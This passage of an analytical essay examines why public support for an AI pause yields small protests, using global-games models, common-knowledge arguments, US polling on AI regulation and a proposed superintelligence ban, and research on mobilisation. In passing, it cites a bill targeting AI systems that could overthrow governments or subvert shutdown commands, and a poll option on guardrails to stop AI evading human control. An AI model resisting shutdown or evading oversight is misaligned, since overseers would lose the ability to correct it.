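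If everyone knew θ exactly, the model would often not predict whether people attack. At θ = 0.4, for example, everyone will attack and win if they all expect the others to attack, but they will all stay at home if they expect nobody to attack, and either expectation would turn out to be correct.

In Morris and Shin's model, nobody knows θ exactly. Each person instead observes a private signal equal to θ plus a random error, much like an impression formed from conversations and reading. Someone with a very low signal thinks the status quo is about to collapse on its own, so she attacks whatever the others do. A person with a slightly higher signal realises that such people exist and will attack, which makes it worthwhile for her to join them, and that in turn encourages people with signals a little higher still. The same reasoning works downwards from people with very high signals, who never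 attack. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cut-off, and each person attacks exactly when her signal is below it.

When private signals are very accurate, the result is simple. The person exactly at the cut-off has no idea whether most people's signals are higher or lower than hers, so to her every turnout from nothing to 100% is equally likely. The chance that turnout reaches θ is then 1 − θ. She is undecided when this chance equals c/b, so the status quo collapses whenever

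θ ≤ 1 − c/b

If the cost is 25% of the reward, people bring down any status quo that takes up to 75% of them to topple, but if the cost rises to 90% of the reward, they bring down only those that take 10% or less.

Angeletos then adds a public signal, a single estimate of θ that everyone sees. It tells people something about θ, but they also know that everyone else is looking at the same number, so they use it to guess what the others will do. The single cut-off is certain to survive only if the public signal is fairly inaccurate compared with the private ones. The condition is

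σₓ/σ_z² ≤ √(2π)

where σₓ is the standard deviation of the errors in private signals and σ_z that of the error in the public one. If private impressions are typically off by 5 percentage points, the public estimate must be off by at least 14. When it is more accurate than that, some values of it again allow two outcomes, one in which many people attack and one in which few do.

Good public information can therefore make a movement's success depend more on what people expect of each other, and those expectations may be pessimistic. If every newspaper reported that winning an AI pause would take two million marchers, readers might all expect the others to march, or all expect them to stay home.

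The model suits currency speculators well, because a speculator profits from a collapse only if she has sold the currency beforehand. It suits a pause less well, because people who stay at home would get the pause too. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* applies the same method to games in which people are less inclined to act the more others do, and lists collective action problems among its uses. These games also have a single outcome, but people's cut-offs differ, in an order that depends on what each person has to gain or lose.

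### Why common knowledge does not cure free riding

*When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...* (2025), by Pinker, is the best-known recent argument that people need common knowledge to coordinate. He argues that no regime could resist tens of millions of discontented citizens acting together, but that they don't do so because they lack this common knowledge. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he explains that people at a demonstration can see the other protesters seeing each other, which lets them coordinate their resistance. *The Naked Truth*, a review of the book, quotes him as saying that protest "can snowball" as pluralistic ignorance unravels.

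But common knowledge raises p, the probability that the march succeeds, without giving marchers a reward that people at home miss. Suppose a million people gather in one place, hear each other call for a pause, and know that everyone has heard. If each wants only the pause and cares only about herself, marching still costs her $100 for an expected gain of one cent, so she will leave it to the others. Common knowledge could even reduce turnout, since a person who is sure that a million others will march can also be sure that they don't need her.

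The same objection applies to Pinker's own examples. Maier (2025), in *Steven Pinker — the problem with 'common knowledge'*, lists bank runs, jokes, nuclear deterrents, show trials and clumsy attempts at seduction among the things Pinker explains with common knowledge. A bank run is a coordination game because a depositor who withdraws early keeps her money, while one who waits may lose it. A revolution is different because it also frees the people who hid indoors. Reviewing the book for New Scientist, Marshall found both "the thoughtful psychologist" and "the overconfident pundit" in it, and the claim that a lack of common knowledge is *the* reason people don't resist does seem overconfident.

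Whether a march for an AI pause is a coordination game or a free-rider problem depends on whether marching brings rewards of its own, and on whether those rewards grow with the crowd. Many people enjoy a large march and feel foolish at a small one. Chwe's protesters include "hangers-on" who like being in a big crowd and don't care about its aims, and he cites scholars who think coordination describes political protest better than free riding does. A larger crowd also makes marching safer, but safety alone doesn't give a self-interested person a reason to march, because even a perfectly safe march takes half a day.

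A march for a pause probably gives people reasons both to free ride and to join in. They would benefit from a pause whether or not they marched, but marching is more rewarding when others march too. Common knowledge should therefore increase turnout among people who would enjoy a large protest or feel proud of having joined one, and have little effect on those who only want the pause.

Group size also matters. Suppose Chwe's four people want something that all four will get if at least three of them go. If exactly two others are going, a third person's choice decides the outcome, so she has good reason to go, even though she would get the benefit without going if all three others went. Common knowledge can help here because it lets her know that she is needed. Almost nobody in a crowd of a million is ever in that position, but a few dozen senior researchers at an AI company might be if their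 employer could not easily replace them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a subgroup may gain by providing a benefit for everyone, but it still has to solve its own collective action problem, and its members may resent the people who contribute nothing. Olson expected little from conditional pledges in large groups, because a person has no reason to sign unless her refusal would make the scheme fail, and in that case she can hold out for a better deal.

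### What people learn from a poll, a march or an open letter

During the 1996 Republican primary, Bob Dole's campaign attacked a rival's tax plan in more than ten thousand paid phone calls to Iowa voters. When critics objected, a spokesman said the calls only repeated the campaign's television commercials. Chwe argues that the calls and the commercials were not equivalent even if the words were the same, because people who saw the commercial knew that many others were seeing it, while people who took a call had little idea whether anyone else had received one.

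Chwe doesn't discuss opinion polls, but a published poll seems to fall between the call and the commercial. Its readers know it is public, but not how many other people have seen or believed it.

A poll also measures opinions, but success in a coordination game depends on how many people take part. If the President read out the 64% figure from the AP-NORC poll on every television channel, it would become common knowledge. People would know that they agreed, but each could still reasonably expect the others to stay at home.

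A televised event deals with the first of these problems. The Macintosh could not exchange data with other computers when Apple introduced it in 1984, so people had little reason to buy one unless others did. Apple advertised it during the Super Bowl, when each viewer knew that much of the country was also watching. Chwe found that popular programmes charged advertisers more per viewer, and that companies were willing to pay the higher price to advertise products that people buy partly because others do. He concedes that beer dominated his sample of such products, so the second finding may only reflect something about beer drinkers.

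A march deals with both problems. The participants can see each other, and each has given up an afternoon to be there, which is better evidence of willingness to act than an answer to a pollster. People at home see the same evidence on television and in photographs. But if only 400 people turn up in a region of several million, everyone who sees the pictures learns that almost everyone else stayed away, and may become less willing to go next time.

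An open letter needs less effort and no common meeting place. Chwe compares ordinary e-mail copies, which show recipients who else received the message, with blind copies, which don't. An open letter with a list of names works like the ordinary copy, since each signatory can see the others and knows that they can see her. For employees of an AI company, the names also show who is taking the risk, and a colleague deciding whether to sign can count how many people her employer would have to punish along with her. An anonymous letter protects the signatories better, but its readers can't tell which of their colleagues have signed.

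## Opinion polls on what should be done about AI development

A march or an open letter can make a majority's view common knowledge only if a majority exists and its members want roughly the same thing. Polls show that most Americans want AI development to be slower and more tightly regulated, but support for a pause ranges from about a fifth to more than two-thirds, depending on the question.

### Whether AI is moving too fast

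AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was about right. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too quickly". The sample came from a probability panel, whose members NORC selects at random instead of letting anyone sign up.

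The majority seems to predate the weeks of alarming news before the poll, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive called for a slowdown. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held that view, while 19% were content with the pace, 2% wanted it to be faster and 16% were not sure. Three years earlier, YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates regulating AI. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% of them wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up.

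Not every pollster gets a figure in this range. An Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026 found 71% saying AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). But Digital Today, a South Korean technology outlet, reports a figure of 70% from Semafor and Gallup and only 44% from Politico. Sampling error can't explain a 26-point gap, so the pollsters probably asked different questions or offered different answer choices.

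### Slowing down, regulating and pausing

Most people who have an opinion on slowing AI development support it, but many have no opinion. In a four-day online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The remaining third were unsure or didn't answer.

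Regulation is at least as popular. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults from a probability panel between 9 and 13 October, and two-thirds said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Among Republicans the share was 54%, according to *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, the Pulse of NH's reprint of ABC's report. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share saying the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Balara's (2026) *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* describes a Fox News poll in which 77% of registered voters called AI regulation extremely or very urgent.

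People are more divided over a pause. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48%, just short of a majority, wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. The pollsters classified people as left or right by their votes in the 2024 presidential election, and 58% of the left and 44% of the right supported a pause. Only 13% of the left and 16% of the right didn't know, so people in neither group must have been much more likely to be unsure.

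CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026, last updated 18 September) reports a poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. People can also dislike AI and still want it to continue. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, yet 50% said AI was good for them personally.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that surpasses human intelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

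The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, the ban would also cover systems that could overthrow governments or subvert shutdown commands. The pause would apply to advanced AI and last until a new federal agency had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, adds that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Senate version (S. 5493) and the House version (H.R. 10538) were still in committee after the November midterm elections.

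Within a week of the announcement, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress had asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

That is 20 points more than the pause received in Politico's poll a few days later, but the two results measure different things. The 68% is better evidence of support for the whole package than for the pause inside it. A voter who wants to outlaw machines that could overthrow a government, but would let companies keep improving their chatbots, agrees with half of the proposal and has to give one answer to all of it. Landes similarly objects to headlines that merge calls for a pause, for regulation and for a ban on superintelligence, which are separate policies.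 Common Dreams also doesn't say whether the voters heard about the prison terms or any argument against the bill.

### How one ban can win and lose

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and asked them to choose between policies two at a time. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. Three policies appeared in different pairs:

- **No regulation.** The makers of AI models would face no additional rules, and users alone would be responsible for illegal activity.
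- **A ban.** Building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until research had proved that they would be safe.
- **Regulatory guardrails.** Companies would have to apply safety and security measures to their most advanced models, including guardrails to prevent people from using AI to create bioweapons and to prevent AI from evading human control.

Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%, and guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The rest of the voters in each pairing were unsure.

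These answers are consistent. If the lift cable in a block of flats is fraying and the landlord offers either to shut the lift down or to leave it running as it is, most tenants will want it shut down. If the choice is instead between shutting it down and fitting a safety brake to keep it running, most will choose the brake. A tenant who prefers the brake to closure, and closure to doing nothing, has answered honestly both times.

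In the survey, 66% of voters preferred guardrails to the ban and 63% preferred the ban to no regulation. These shares add up to 129%, so at least 29% of voters must hold both preferences. A campaigner for a pause can count these voters as supporters, and a lobbyist for an AI company can count them as opponents, without either misquoting the survey.

Support for the ban depended less on party than on the alternative offered. When the alternative was guardrails instead of no regulation, support fell from 73% to 26% among Democrats and from 56% to 18% among Republicans. The survey also found that support for a ban on local data centres was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but 38% when the alternative was a data centre with guardrails.

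*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the survey, concludes that people support the ban more because they refuse to leave AI unregulated than because they want prohibition. This seems right for many voters, but the 63% is still relevant, because which figure matters depends on what will happen without a ban. If Congress is about to pass strict standards, 21% is the better guide to how many people would still want a ban. If Congress is going to pass nothing, the choice voters face is closer to the one in which the ban won.

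The descriptions of the options probably affected the result too. Voters who believe that guardrails would stop AI from evading human control have little reason to want a ban as well, but those who doubt it might choose differently. According to the report, most of its policy questions set each option against its strongest objection, but the descriptions of these three options include hardly any objections. They don't mention that a ban might delay new medicines, or that supporters of light regulation think it would help America stay ahead of China.

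Campaigners call this policy a pause, but the survey labelled it a ban and the report's charts label it "an outright ban". "Pause" sounds milder and might have attracted more support. A pollster could easily test this by using one word for half of the sample and the other word for the rest.

### What changes when the question changes

The table lists proposals that would halt work on more powerful AI, in order of support.

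| What respondents considered | For | Against, or for the alternative | Who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they can control it (agree or disagree) | 82% | 8% | Advocacy body |
| Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (support or oppose) | 68% | 25% | Progressive pollster |
| Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | Advocacy body |
| Pause, or continue | 48% | 31% | News outlet |
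| Temporary ban, or guardrails | 21% | 66% | Advocacy body |

The 82% comes from the same June survey as the 63% and the 21%. It is so high partly because of the agree/disagree format. People tend to agree with a statement that sounds reasonable, particularly if they haven't thought much about the subject, and the format doesn't make them compare it with anything else. The statement also concerned only AI smarter than humans, which made it narrower than the ban, so the format can't account for the whole difference.

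People can give answers that seem inconsistent when they judge statements one at a time. In a Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*. But 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. At least 24% must have called both likely, although it is hard to see how both could happen. In the same survey, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, compared with the 33% in the ABC poll who saw a high risk of extinction.

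The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, found similar overlap. Nearly three-quarters of adults in its survey supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it was proven safe, so more than a third must have supported both. They may have wanted development to stop now and resume slowly, but some would presumably have been satisfied with slow development alone.

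Pollsters can also describe one option more attractively than the other. The 2025 Axios Harris poll offered a choice between getting AI right, even if that meant slower progress, and rushing development at the risk of mistakes. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% preferred to get it right. Given this wording, it is surprising that as many as 23% chose to rush.

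Mentioning a policy's drawbacks usually lowers support for it. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, found that 79% of voters wanted AI companies to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them. But Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) puts support for more government oversight at 57% when the question included "even if it means slower AI progress". The policies also differ, so the drawback may explain only part of the difference in support. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 84% agreed that losing control of AI was a serious risk that Congress should address, while 59% of voters supported government safety testing after reading arguments on both sides, including that testing could slow American development.

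Poll respondents who are critical of AI can go from a majority to a minority when the question gives people an easy way to avoid choosing. In the ABC poll, conducted by Ipsos, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. In the Reuters poll, which Ipsos conducted three weeks earlier, only 39% said AI was having a negative impact and 11% a positive one, while the other half were unsure or gave no answer. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in three weeks. More probably, many people lean against AI without feeling sure about it, and they choose the critical answer only when the question leaves them little choice.

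An advocacy body can get a favourable headline without asking anything dishonest, by choosing which options to compare. In an earlier poll of closely contested seats, the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reported that 81% of voters preferred guardrails to no regulation, which is the easiest comparison for guardrails to win. Sponsorship can't explain the general result, though, because polls for Reuters, Fox News and ABC also found majorities for caution. The institute deserves some credit for publishing its full wording, which lets readers see how the answers changed from one pairing to the next.

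Its results call for more caution because the respondents came from opt-in web panels, which people join by choice. The AI Policy Institute reports that, in the June survey, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those aged 65 and over. The ABC poll found that younger adults were more likely than older adults to call AI bad for society, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* says that people under 30 in the AP-NORC poll were more concerned than people over 60. The questions differ, but a sample that gets the direction of the age difference wrong may be unrepresentative in other ways. This matters less for the ban, because the 63% and the 21% come from the same survey.

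### Whether competition with China changes minds

Large majorities favoured caution on AI in two polls that mentioned foreign competition. Such a mention should weaken support for slowing AI if that support is soft. In the Reuters poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. In the Fox News poll that Balara (2025) describes in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach, and two in ten favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

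These results suggest that support for caution doesn't disappear as soon as someone mentions China. But caution is easy to endorse, and a voter may imagine a careful America that still stays ahead, which would be harder to imagine with a pause. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 55% supported and 26% opposed working with other countries on shared safety standards after reading that this could slow America while China carried on without restrictions. A fairer test of support for a pause would give voters the same warning and then ask whether America should pause anyway.

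People in other countries also lean towards safety, to varying degrees. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. A proposal might aim at safety or innovation, rely on governments or companies, and operate nationally or internationally. From these choices, the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered without asking people directly whether they valued safety.

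People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, about four times the difference that either of the other features made. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China the estimate pointed the same way but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). The 12-point difference is not directly comparable with the 50-point lead for safety in the Reuters poll, because the other features also influenced each choice, but it shows that Americans favour safety even when they aren't asked about it directly.

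### The majority that exists

Polls consistently find a majority for slower and more regulated development. Pollsters with different sponsors and methods have found it, it includes most Republicans on several questions, and it holds at least when a question briefly mentions competition with China. A majority supports a pause when the alternative is no regulation or when the pause comes with a ban on superintelligence, but not when people can choose mandatory standards instead. There is no sign of a majority for ending all AI development permanently. A permanent ban on superintelligence alone may well be popular, but the Data for Progress result doesn't establish this because the question also included the pause.

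Many of the 64% who think AI is developing too quickly would therefore probably prefer regulation to the pause the San Francisco marchers wanted. But even if only the 21% who chose a temporary ban over guardrails are potential marchers, that is still tens of millions of Americans, so the wording of polls can't explain why only about 400 people came.

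## Surveys of how much people care and what they would do

A poll counts someone who lies awake worrying about AI the same as someone who first thought about it when the pollster called, even though the issue is more salient to the first person. Political scientists use the term "issue public" for the minority who act on an issue by voting on it, writing letters about it and going to meetings. A small issue public can defeat a large but less committed majority, which is a common explanation for why gun control has failed in the United States.

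Suppose a region has five million adults, and 21% of them, about a million people, would choose a temporary ban on more powerful AI over guardrails. If 1% of that million cared enough to march, the crowd would be about 10,000, or 25 times the 400 who marched in San Francisco in July. Low salience alone could explain a crowd of 400 only if about one in 2,600 cared enough to march. If more of them care that much, something else is stopping some of them from marching.

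### Where AI ranks among other problems

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Without prompting, people ranked the use of AI low among their concerns, as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), only 9% of people named AI when asked for the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, while 58% named climate change.

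These surveys predate the events of 2026, and more recent evidence suggests that concern has grown. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings, and the think tank IPPR describes British concern as "rising sharply". But people can worry more about AI than they did last year and still care more about the price of food. The 77% of voters who told Fox News that AI regulation was extremely or very urgent didn't have to rank it against anything else. Repeating the June 2025 question would show whether AI has moved up the list.

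Support for a policy is also a poor guide to how strongly people feel. The message-testing firm Engagious (2026) found that people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

The changes people have already made in their own lives are a better guide. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll in which almost one in four British adults said that warnings about AI had led them to use it less or stop. In the same poll, 37% wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards were in place, and another 18% wanted to stop it altogether. The figure for behaviour relies on self-reported actions and motives, and most of these people had only cut down. Still, it suggests that a sizeable minority cares enough to accept some inconvenience. A person can also use a chatbot less without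 anyone noticing and without waiting for others.

### Which dangers make people willing to act

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults to test whether some AI harms make people more willing to act than others. Participants read about a harm, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. The trial's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned eight groups and gave job losses, warfare, surveillance and existential risk as examples of the harms. It proposed measuring both what people intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

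Social Change Lab randomly assigned people to groups that read about different harms from AI, so differences between the groups should reflect what they read and not who they were. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* uses these results to argue that campaigners should lead with harms closer to people's everyday lives.

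The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is scaled relative to the most effective harm, so extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act on it. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. If there were eight equal groups, each had about 430 people, and a difference of up to six percentage points between two groups' signing rates could easily be chance. The gap between 100 and 14 may therefore represent a modest difference in what people did.

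The trial also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of harms, because the researchers didn't assign people to be angry, and people who are already inclined to act may anger more easily. The finding does fit Social Change Lab's earlier article in Waging Nonviolence (2025), which put grievances first among five ingredients of a successful movement.

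Trippenbach and colleagues also found that messages about existential risk ranked lowest overall. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18, and asked which message in each set would make them most and least likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

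This method can only rank messages against each other. Someone who would never contact a representative still has to choose the message most likely to make her do it, so the results don't show that messages about jobs would lead anyone to protest. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. That may help explain why job losses did less well in the British trial. The British trial also included environmental harms, which the American test did not.

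Extinction is a much more effective argument when a survey asks for people's opinion than when it asks whether they would act. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the survey conducted for the Future of Life Institute, found that 66% of American adults called potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Only one other reason, that AI could become impossible to control, got as much agreement. Many people evidently accept the extinction argument without feeling much urge to act on it.

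### Why extinction might leave people unmoved

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers, but acknowledge that they infer all three from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

The barrier the paper calls mortality avoidance comes from terror management theory, which holds that people become defensive when something reminds them of death. A person who hears that AI could kill everyone may dismiss the warning to protect herself from the thought. But the paper also credits *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion and policy. It explains this apparent exception by saying that memories of the Second World War made the destruction easy for viewers to relate to. That may be true, but the film must also have reminded viewers of death, and not all of them dismissed its warning.

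Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps multiplying. The paper cites experiments showing that it affects even highly educated people who know about it. The bias could explain why few people in the Bryson Gillette survey thought that AI as capable as human experts would quickly lead to superhuman AI, but they may equally have considered the idea and disagreed with it. Despite the bias, most Americans think AI is developing too fast.

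The self-reference effect is people's tendency to remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. A parent can imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot more easily than machines taking over the world. This barrier fits the message test best, although the effect concerns memory, and remembering a danger is different from acting on it. There is some evidence that storytelling can overcome this barrier. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study of several stories about AI, in which the most compelling was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports.

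People may also be unmoved by extinction because they think it is unlikely. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, found that people wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction. But the median American put its probability this century, from any cause, at 5%. One reader of the essay about Social Change Lab's trial replied that the arguments for extinction risk were wrong, and that they would join a movement against the harms AI is already causing but not one devoted to extinction risk. Better storytelling would probably not persuade that reader to protest about extinction risk.

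### The belief that companies will build it anyway

Many people who want a pause expect AI companies to develop superhuman AI anyway. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause, but 67% expected somebody to develop superhuman AI. These figures imply that at least three in ten respondents both supported a pause and expected superhuman AI to arrive. Only 23% expected something to prevent it, and some of them thought the obstacle would be technical rather than political, so fewer than 23% expected a government to stop it.

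Resignation was most common among people who knew more about AI. The survey tested respondents on what current systems can do, and 77% of high scorers expected superhuman AI, compared with 54% of low scorers. High scorers were also more likely to call extinction a good reason not to develop it (79% versus 48%). The people with the strongest reasons to protest may therefore be among the most doubtful that protest would work.

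The earlier condition for joining a march, qB + pb > c, shows why such doubt matters. The left-hand side is what a supporter expects to gain, partly by influencing the outcome and partly by taking part in a success. Now let u be the probability, as she sees it, that companies will build superhuman AI whatever anyone does. Her march can only succeed if that is false, so the condition becomes

(1 − u)(qB + pb) > c

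where q (her chance of deciding the matter) and p (the march's chance of success) now assume that AI can still be stopped.

In the earlier example, with a $400 reward for a successful march and a $100 cost, she marched if p was above 25%. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is unstoppable, then p, the chance that the march succeeds if AI can be stopped, has to be above 50%. If she thinks that chance is 75%, she only breaks even when p is 100%, so no crowd is large enough to bring her out. She then behaves like someone with a threshold of 100%, even if she cares a great deal and knows that most people agree with her. People who march because they think it is right or enjoy the company are less affected, since their reward doesn't depend on winning.

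However, people can expect superhuman AI without believing that protest is useless. One supporter of a pause might expect companies to build it safely after the pause ends. Another might be pessimistic only because she thinks nobody else will protest. The survey had no question about whether mass protest would change the outcome, so its results can't distinguish these people from fatalists. The results show that pessimism is common, but they don't show that it stops people from protesting.

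### From intention to attendance

People who say they will march often don't. Klandermans and Oegema questioned residents of a community near Amsterdam before and after a mass demonstration in The Hague in 1983 against the deployment of nuclear cruise missiles. About 75% sympathised with the movement, about 10% intended to go, and about 4% went, so roughly 60% of those who intended to go did not.

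Far more people dropped out between sympathy and intention than between intention and attendance. Polls on AI mostly measure sympathy, so asking about intentions would give a much better estimate of turnout, even if that estimate were still more than double the actual number. The Dutch figures also suggest how large an AI march could be. About one sympathiser in 18 attended the demonstration in The Hague, compared with one in 2,600 in the example region of five million adults. The Dutch movement had been organising for years and had a specific decision to oppose, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of salience.

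Researchers have found it easier to record what people intend to do than to follow them afterwards. CAST's *How the People’s Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026) evaluated community screenings of a 50-minute film about climate change and nature loss in Britain. Among attendees surveyed within 80 minutes of the start, 59% intended to contact a politician, compared with 74% of those surveyed after more than two hours. The discussion after the film may have persuaded some of them, but keen people are also more likely to stay late. Areas with more screenings went on to have more petition signatures, and each extra screening was associated with 17% higher weekly odds that the local MP would sign the campaign's call. These area-wide figures don't show whether the attendees who intended to contact a politician did so.

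The petition in Social Change Lab's trial avoids this problem because the researchers could see who signed. But signing took only a moment, and every participant was shown the petition. A quarter of them signed, which is consistent with a public that cares only a little. It is also consistent with people caring more but leaving the demanding work to others, or never having been asked to do anything.

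### Low salience as a result of weak mobilisation

People may care little about AI partly because few campaigners or politicians have tried to make them care. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions, not the public, to take existential risk from AI seriously. A Social Change Lab report, cited in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, describes most advocacy as "insider-focused". On this account, AI's low ranking is both an effect and a cause of weak mobilisation, because voters seldom raise an issue that politicians don't mention, and politicians then have little reason to mention it.

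Evidence from past public warnings only partly supports this argument. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk signed by prominent figures. A major international summit on AI safety that November had little effect on those searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a Californian teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Search data are volatile, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge, but they suggest that a single relatable tragedy can attract more attention than several expert warnings.

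How people respond to a warning about AI also depends on who gives it. When Engagious cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, liberals found the argument fairly convincing but conservatives did not. Leaders of AI companies may therefore make AI a more important issue mainly for people who already lean towards regulation, and conservatives may need to hear the warnings from someone else.

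The warnings of September 2026 came from inside the industry and received far more coverage. Afterwards, the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast had barely changed since February, but that share doesn't measure how much people care. The majority could have included many more people willing to march in September than in February, and only repeating a question about priorities or willingness to act would show the change.

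## Surveys of hidden views and of what people think others think

Polls on AI rarely measure whether people are hiding their support for a pause or misjudging how many others share it. Researchers have methods for detecting both, and have used them widely on climate change but hardly at all on AI risk.

### Measuring what people hide

The most direct method is to vary who will see the answers. A researcher lets a random half of a sample answer anonymously and tells the other half that colleagues or neighbours will see their names beside their answers. If 45% of the anonymous half say they want a pause but only 38% of the named half do, at least 7% of people hide that wish when others will see their answers. The true share could be higher, because each person who falsely claims to want a pause offsets one who hides the wish.

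Ordinary polls, such as AP-NORC's, supply only the anonymous side of this comparison. The missing half is what the same people say at work.

Some people don't trust a promise of anonymity, or don't want even a stranger to think badly of them. The list experiment protects them by never asking about the sensitive view on its own. Suppose a researcher shows 500 people four statements, such as "I own a pet" and "I have been to Canada", and asks how many are true of them, but not which. She shows another 500 people the same four and a fifth: "I want the government to halt work on more powerful AI." If someone in the second group answers "three", she can't tell whether the AI statement is one of them. But if the first group averages 1.90 and the second 2.25, the difference of 0.35 means that about 35% of people agree with the fifth statement. If only 25% agree when the researcher asks another group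 directly, then about 10% of people are hiding the view.

The method is much less precise than a direct question. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of about 1, the estimate of 35% has a margin of error of 12 percentage points, so the hidden 10% could be due to chance. Cutting the margin to five points would take about 3,000 people in each group, whereas a direct question needs fewer than 400 in total. The method also fails to protect anyone who agrees with all five statements, since an answer of "five" reveals that she agrees with the sensitive one.

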